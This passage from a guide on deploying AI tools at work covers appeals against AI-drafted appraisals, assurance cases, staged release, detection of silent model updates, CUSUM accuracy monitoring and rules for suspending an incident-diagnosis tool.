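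The head of engineering cannot review all 120 files herself, because at half an hour each they would take 60 hours. She has to rely on the team leads' judgements, which is acceptable if the leads made them independently. A manager from another team should also assess a sample of engineers without seeing the first lead's ratings, to check whether their ratings agree.

The engineer needs a way to challenge the result, and EU law only partly provides one. Article 86 of the AI Act gives her an explanation of certain decisions but no right to have them changed. The GDPR's right to contest a decision applies when the decision is fully automated. If a team lead really made the decision, neither law guarantees an appeal, although national employment law may. The company should therefore write one into its own policy:

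1. The engineer receives the final appraisal, the tool's draft and the evidence behind each statement. She can correct facts and add work that the tool could not see.
2. A reviewer with the right technical knowledge, from outside her management line, reads the work and her response before looking at the score, the draft or the lead's rating.
3. The reviewer can change the rating and any pay decision based on it, and gives written reasons.
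4. The company does not dismiss her on the basis of the disputed appraisal until the review is over.
5. Nobody may hold the appeal against her or against a lead who supports it.

The Platform Work Directive gives platforms two weeks to answer a worker's request for a review, which can serve as a benchmark for speed. In a redundancy round, the appeal deadline must also leave engineers enough time to collect evidence before they lose access to the company's systems.

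The company should have the reviewers who handle appeals also examine a random sample of uncontested appraisals, because a small number of appeals does not show that the appraisals are fair. Engineers may be afraid to complain, or may not know that a colleague's record was more complete than theirs. Suppose three of the 120 engineers appeal, and the reviewers find that four out of 20 uncontested appraisals have the wrong rating. At that rate, about 23 of the 117 engineers who did not appeal were wrongly rated, and the company would have to recheck all the appraisals.

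## Deciding to rely on the tool and when to withdraw it

After the tests and drills, someone has to decide whether engineers may act on the tool's advice. An assurance case puts the reasons for that decision in writing so that other people can challenge them. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) describes a vehicle project whose researchers listed the minimum a case should cover: what the system is, where it will operate, how trustworthy it must be there, whether it meets that standard, and whether it will still meet it after conditions change.

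### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim about one use under stated conditions. An argument connects the claim to the evidence, and reviewers then look for doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call defeaters in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. Under their method, Assurance 2.0, a case is finished only when its writers have refuted every doubt or openly accepted it as a residual risk. The writers keep the refuted doubts on file because later reviewers may raise them again.

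The method also separates what someone measured from what the company wants to know. For example, "The tool was right in 90 of 136 reports on injected faults" is a measurement, and the writers have to justify the step from it to the useful claim, "Engineers will save time by acting on its reports next year."

One way to justify relying on a system is to show that it is no worse than a baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this as a comparative argument. The argument works for Example B because the drills measure how engineers do without the tool, but it works poorly for Example A's scores because nobody knows how often managers rate people wrongly.

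### A case for the payment tool

All the results below are invented. The thresholds come from the criterion already set for the tool.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If payments fail within two hours of a release on one of the 30 named services, the engineer on call may undo the release that the tool blames, after comparing servers with and without it |
| Conditions | Model build of 14 October and prompt 37; logs and metrics available; calibrated confidence of at least 36% |
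| Argument | Enough reports are right, and the comparison catches enough of the wrong ones, for engineers to save time on average |
| Evidence about the tool | 90 of 136 reports blaming a release were right on injected faults (66%, interval 58% to 74%) |
| Evidence about the check | Engineers caught 42 of 48 wrong reports in a second round of drills (88%, interval 75% to 94%) |
| Evidence from supervised use | Over six months, repairs were no slower with the report than without it |

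Reviewers from another team then raised five doubts.

| Doubt | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults may be harder than injected ones | In replay and shadow mode, 27 of 42 such reports were right (64%) | Refuted |
| The company chose the mix of injected faults | Reweighting to last year's mix gives 65%, with a lower end of 54% | Refuted |
| Undoing a release may be unsafe if it changed the database | The release software blocks the undo in those cases | Refuted |
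| The comparison may catch fewer than 80% of wrong reports | At 75%, engineers would still save about 11 minutes per report | Accepted as a residual risk |
| Some releases reach every server at once, which leaves nothing to compare | None | Defeats the claim |

Eight of the 30 services release to all their servers at once. An engineer responding to a failure there would have to undo the release without the check, and the break-even accuracy without the check is 60%. The tool was right in 24 of 36 reports on those services, or 67%, but the interval runs from 50% to 80%, so its true accuracy could be below break-even. The evidence therefore doesn't support acting on the tool's reports for those services.

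The claim still holds only for the 22 services that release in stages, and only while some servers still run the old version. The company has to recalculate the evidence for those services alone. The tool was right in 66 of 100 reports on them, and the lower end of the interval, 56%, is still well above 36%. On the other eight services, engineers may treat the report as a lead but must confirm the cause themselves.

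The test results did not show this problem, because the tool was about equally accurate on both groups of services. A reviewer found it by asking when the comparison would be impossible.

### Two cases for Example A

Each function of Example A needs its own case. For forecasting, suppose the claim is that the head of engineering may promise customers the date that the tool is 85% confident a project will meet. Of 40 later projects, 31 (78%) finished by that date, a shortfall that could be due to chance. A reviewer points out that some teams began using coding agents during the trial. Those teams met the date in only 10 of 16 projects, and a result that low would occur about 2% of the time if the forecasts were sound. The other teams met it in 21 of 24. The evidence still supports the claim for teams whose way of working has not changed since the period covered by the tool's training data.

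Suppose the company claims that the head of engineering may use the yearly scores to choose whose files to read before she cuts jobs. Most of the people the tool flags may be performing adequately. Restricting the claim to engineers with a full year of recorded work doesn't resolve this doubt. Underperformance is rare among them too, which leads to the same false flags, so the company should abandon the claim.

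### What can be assured

The payment case depends on the server comparison at least as much as on the tool. This reflects what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability view, one side of a dispute about AI assurance. Because testing alone cannot give very high confidence, they want engineers to understand thoroughly how critical components work internally and affect one another. Nobody understands a large learned model that well, so they want simpler guards around it.

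People who take the trustworthiness view look for evidence about the AI component itself, such as the quality of its training data and its behaviour on unusual inputs. The University of York's AMLAS method, for example, guides developers in building a safety case for a machine-learning component. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings.

The dependability view implies that a reliable guard should check the tool's advice before anyone acts on it. The oversight experiments found that a person who has just read a persuasive report is a weak guard. Ordinary software could do part of this job by calculating failure rates with and without the release and keeping the "undo" button inactive unless the difference was large. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where a result is hard to produce but easy to check. Diagnosis fits that description, because comparing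 two groups of servers is much easier than finding one cause among 30 services. Checking an appraisal properly takes nearly as much work as writing it, so this kind of guard is less useful there.

Evidence about the component is still useful because guards miss some errors. If the comparison catches 80% of wrong reports, engineers act on a wrong report in 11% of uses when the tool is 45% accurate, but in 7% when it is 65% accurate. However, customers who rent a language model usually cannot inspect its training data, so they can gather only part of the evidence that AMLAS calls for.

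Bloomfield and Rushby place the two views on a spectrum and accept that many systems need both, partly because some guards need AI to perceive their surroundings. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue for concentrating on the "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". A buyer has little choice but to do the same, because it controls how its engineers use the model but very little about the model itself.

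### The criticisms in "Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong"

This paper by Bloomfield and Rushby is mainly about the safety frameworks of companies that build the most advanced AI. They see three ways assurance can fail: it may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the people affected.

On risks, Bloomfield and Rushby object that developers define the system too narrowly, as the model alone, and leave out the people and services around it. Preston and colleagues found the same problem in 22 demonstration projects on AI and autonomous technology, only one of which used a method for understanding the wider work system. Bloomfield and Rushby add that minor harms can become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. They also report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by software failing to meet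 its specification. Investigators traced the failures to the requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. The doubt that defeated the payment claim also concerned the requirements, since the tool worked as specified but the written conditions were wrong.

They argue that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) give very low confidence. They compare correcting a model by training it further to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because the component that needs guarding is also the safeguard. They also warn that people who write assurance cases tend to look for supporting evidence, so they recommend that someone write a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe.

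Assurance 2.0 requires a case to be so complete that nobody can conceive of new information that would overturn it. A payment company would never finish such a case for a diagnostic tool. The framework's developers also have an interest in its adoption. But they say the rigour should depend on the decision, particularly on how much harm a bad one could do before anyone noticed and whether the company could recover. By that test, the gas-alarm function needs a far stronger case than the payment tool, which needs only a fairly light one because a wrong undo shows up within minutes.

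### Release stages

The company should widen the tool's use in stages, each with its own signature.

| Stage | What engineers may do | Evidence that opens it | Who signs | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing, because they do not see the reports | The tool has passed fault injection and replay, and the records are complete | Head of platform engineering | An engineer from another team, who checks the accepted causes |
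| Advice with full checking | Read the report, but establish the cause independently before acting | Reports arrive in time, and the tool abstains when data are missing | Manager of the on-call team | The same engineer, who marks a sample of reports again |
| Reliance within named limits | Undo a release on the 22 services after the comparison alone | The assurance case has no open doubts, the drills meet the 80% limit, and the team has worked a week without the tool | The executive who answers for outages | Someone outside the department, who writes the counter-case |

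Whoever signs the last stage should list each residual risk, so that nobody can later claim that an accepted risk was unforeseen. The reviewer must be able to delay the release and should gain nothing from the tool being released, which rules out the vendor and the manager who promised the board a saving. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, the reviewer should come from outside the company, and the person responsible for plant safety should sign.

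For Example A, the head of HR should sign alongside the head of engineering. A works council may also have to agree before shadow mode begins, because the tool already processes data about employees in that mode.

### Changes that void the evidence

Each signature covers the system as the company tested it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases in general need attention throughout a system's life. The company needs to give staff a list of the evidence that each change puts in doubt.

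| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or the same model from another host | Accuracy, calibration and engineers' ability to spot errors | Fault injection, replay and drills |
| Edited prompt or diagnostic procedure | Accuracy on the faults it targets, and possibly on others | Replay on both groups of incidents |
| New or altered data source | Abstention, and findings that use that source | Tests with missing data, and faults that appear in that source |
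| New service, or an old one split in two | The stated conditions of use | Fault injection on that service, which stays outside the claim until it passes |
| New way of releasing software | The server comparison | Drills |

The last two changes are easy to miss because the tool itself stays the same. If a team switches one of the 22 services to releasing everywhere at once, the team removes the guard without knowing that anyone relied on it. The company should record the conditions of use where the platform engineers will see them, such as in the settings that control releases.

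Changing the model can also alter quality in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Ghosh and colleagues ran Diviner on two AI platforms, Claude and Codex. Its scores for finding the exact cause were almost identical (30% and 31%), but its groundedness score was 65% on Claude and 74% on Codex.

### How Meta updates Diviner

Meta changes Diviner's written procedures and tools without retraining the model. The process has six steps:

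1. Software groups failures that recur in reviewed investigations and proposes the smallest change that could fix them. A missing check leads to a new or revised "skill", the written instructions for one diagnostic task, while checks in the wrong order lead to a revised workflow.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the proposal has an owner, a scope and a version number, and requests only permitted capabilities.
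3. The old and new versions investigate the same past incidents, using the same alerts and saved query results. Neither sees the reviewed cause or later discussion.
4. The team compares accuracy, groundedness, speed and use of tools. The target cases must improve, and other relevant cases must not get materially worse.
5. The owner of the procedure reads the change, the reasons for it and the replay results, then approves, revises or rejects it.
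6. An approved change gets a new version number, and the team monitors it and can reverse it.

Meta has completed more than 100 of these cycles, which produced proposals for about 30 new skills. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them. That could mean the earlier checks remove most bad proposals, or that owners rarely reject anything. Measured quality was 20% to 40% higher for the updated skills, but Ghosh and colleagues caution that few incidents have occurred since the changes and that the mix of incidents may have changed. They say the team would have to compare old and new versions on later incidents that weren't used to create the update to show that the updates help.

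A small company can follow the same steps with a spreadsheet. In Example B, the owner of the authorisation service would approve changes to how the tool diagnoses that service. The company should also keep about a quarter of its saved incidents away from whoever edits the prompt.

### When a supplier changes the model unannounced

Diviner's process covers changes that Meta makes itself, but a supplier may also change a model without telling the customers who use it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per service per year, and 34 of these affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found no changes in 19 services from OpenAI. Two of the providers they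 contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply.

A fixed version name offers only partial protection. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but none let outsiders verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. The same model can also behave differently on another host. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

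Faults in a supplier's systems can have the same effect. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 without changing its interface. One misrouted up to 16% of requests.

Chishti and colleagues propose that customers control updates. The customer writes rules the model must meet, groups its tests by type of risk, and blocks an update if any group scores below its limit. For the payment tool, one group could cover missing data and another could cover faults that follow a harmless release. In a small trial with seven Claude models and 25 prompts, login code stayed reliable, but structured output, such as data in a fixed format, changed noticeably between models, which an overall average could have hidden. The researchers chose their limits by intuition, and some answers passed in one run and failed in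 the next.

A gate works only if the customer knows the model has been updated. Chauvin and colleagues' method sends the model a single letter and requests one token of output, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares their averages from two periods and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Hourly checks on one service would cost about $0.14 a year, but only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text and costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method of that kind. Either method can detect a change, but the customer still has to rerun its own tests to find out whether the diagnoses got worse.

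A customer can therefore take several precautions:

- use a fixed version where the supplier offers one, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises;
- require notice of changes in the contract, including changes to filters and hidden instructions;
- obtain written permission to test, since six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms that could restrict benchmarking;
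- run a cheap change detector daily and a set of saved incidents weekly;
- return to full checking as soon as either shows a change.

A promise of compensation is a weaker protection. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) points out that such a promise is worth only what the customer can collect, and that some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026.

### Detecting a fall in accuracy from few cases

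For the payment tool, the company should count right and wrong reports for each class of fault. It should also count abstentions, failed queries, late reports and skipped comparisons. A rise in failed queries may reveal a broken data source before any diagnosis goes wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) likewise separates tests for changes in the data from tests for a decline in performance.

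Suppose the tool identifies a release as the cause in five reports a month on the 22 services. After three months, eight of the 15 have been right. That is 53%, but the interval runs from 30% to 75%, so accuracy could still be the approved 65% or could have fallen below the 36% break-even. A quarterly average would take too long to distinguish between the two.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations as they occur. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes it as effective for subtle, gradual changes. To detect a fall in accuracy from 65% to 35%, the chart adds one for each wrong report and subtracts one for each correct report, but the count never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the count reaches a chosen limit.

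| Alarm limit | Average wait for a false alarm, at 65% accuracy | Average wait for a true alarm, at 35% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 reports (6 months) | 7 reports (6 weeks) |
| 4 | 65 reports (13 months) | 10 reports (2 months) |
| 5 | 136 reports (27 months) | 13 reports (11 weeks) |

*KAISEN* (2026) found the same trade-off when it tested CUSUM alarms on models that predict disease. Out of 48 simulated runs, a sensitive setting detected a change in 41 but raised 59 false alarms, while a setting half as sensitive detected it in 38 and raised 11.

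The right limit depends on how much longer outages last when a team suspends a good tool or keeps a bad one. If engineers make the comparison, a tool with 65% accuracy saves about 11 minutes per report, so suspending it for a month adds about an hour to outages in total. A tool with 35% accuracy adds less than a minute per report if engineers make the comparison and almost 19 minutes if they skip it. A limit of 4 is reasonable as long as engineers make the comparison, because both mistakes then add little time to outages.

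### A worked example

Suppose the supplier changes the model on 1 March without telling anyone, and the company has no change detector. The next 12 reports that blame a release turn out as follows.

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
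| Count | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The count reaches 4 in mid-May, and the on-call manager suspends reliance on the tool that day. Accuracy may not have fallen, since five right out of 12 is still compatible with 65%, so the team reruns the injected faults for the 22 services on the current model. This time 41 of 104 reports that blame a release are right, or 39%, with an interval of 31% to 49%. The upper end is far below 65%, so accuracy has fallen. The tool also no longer meets its criterion, because the lower end is below 36%.

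Running the tool on 40 saved faults each week would have revealed the problem in early March, because the number of right answers would have dropped from about 26 to about 16. Saved tests are the quickest way to catch a changed model, but the company also needs the live count to catch problems those tests cannot contain, such as a new kind of fault.

### When to suspend the tool

The company should write its suspension rules before launch, while nobody has a reason to defend the tool.

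| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The count reaches 4 | Full checking of every report | The tool passes the injected faults again |
| The model changes, or a detector suggests that it has | Full checking | The new version passes every group of tests |
| Engineers skip the comparison in two incidents in a month | Full checking | The team fixes the cause and passes a drill |
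| The tool stops saving its queries or evidence | No reliance | Records are complete again |
| The tool attributes a real gas leak to a drifting detector | The gas-alarm function stops | An independent investigation, and a new assurance case |

The last rule stops the function after one missed leak. A single miss does not prove that the tool exceeds its limit, because a tool that misses one leak in 100 on average has an 18% chance of missing at least one of the first 20. The station should stop the function anyway, because waiting for statistical proof would mean waiting for more missed leaks.

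Any engineer on call should be able to suspend the tool, but only the executive who approved relying on it should be able to restore it. If two suspensions in a year have different causes, the company should reopen the whole assurance case. It should withdraw the tool permanently if the evidence doesn't support even a narrower claim, or if engineers do as well without the tool.

### Working without the tool

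Suspending the tool is safe only if people can still do the work without it. Besides giving its engineers regular practice, the payment company should keep written diagnostic procedures, direct access to the monitoring data and enough engineers on the rota to handle every incident unaided. If it has cut the rota from 12 engineers to six because the tool saves time, its managers will be reluctant to suspend the tool when they should. Working without the tool for one week each quarter would show whether the rota is still large enough.

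At the compressor station, operators treat every gas alarm as a leak until a portable detector shows otherwise. In Example A, team leads write appraisals from the original work, and project managers go back to the simulation that uses past ticket counts.

Withdrawing Example A also means reviewing the appraisals it has already drafted, because these can affect people's pay for years, whereas a payment incident ends when payments resume. If the company discovers in June that a model change in March made the drafts harsher, it should use its records to find every appraisal the tool has drafted since March. A manager who has not seen those drafts should reassess the employees' work, and the company should correct any pay decision that depended on the drafts.
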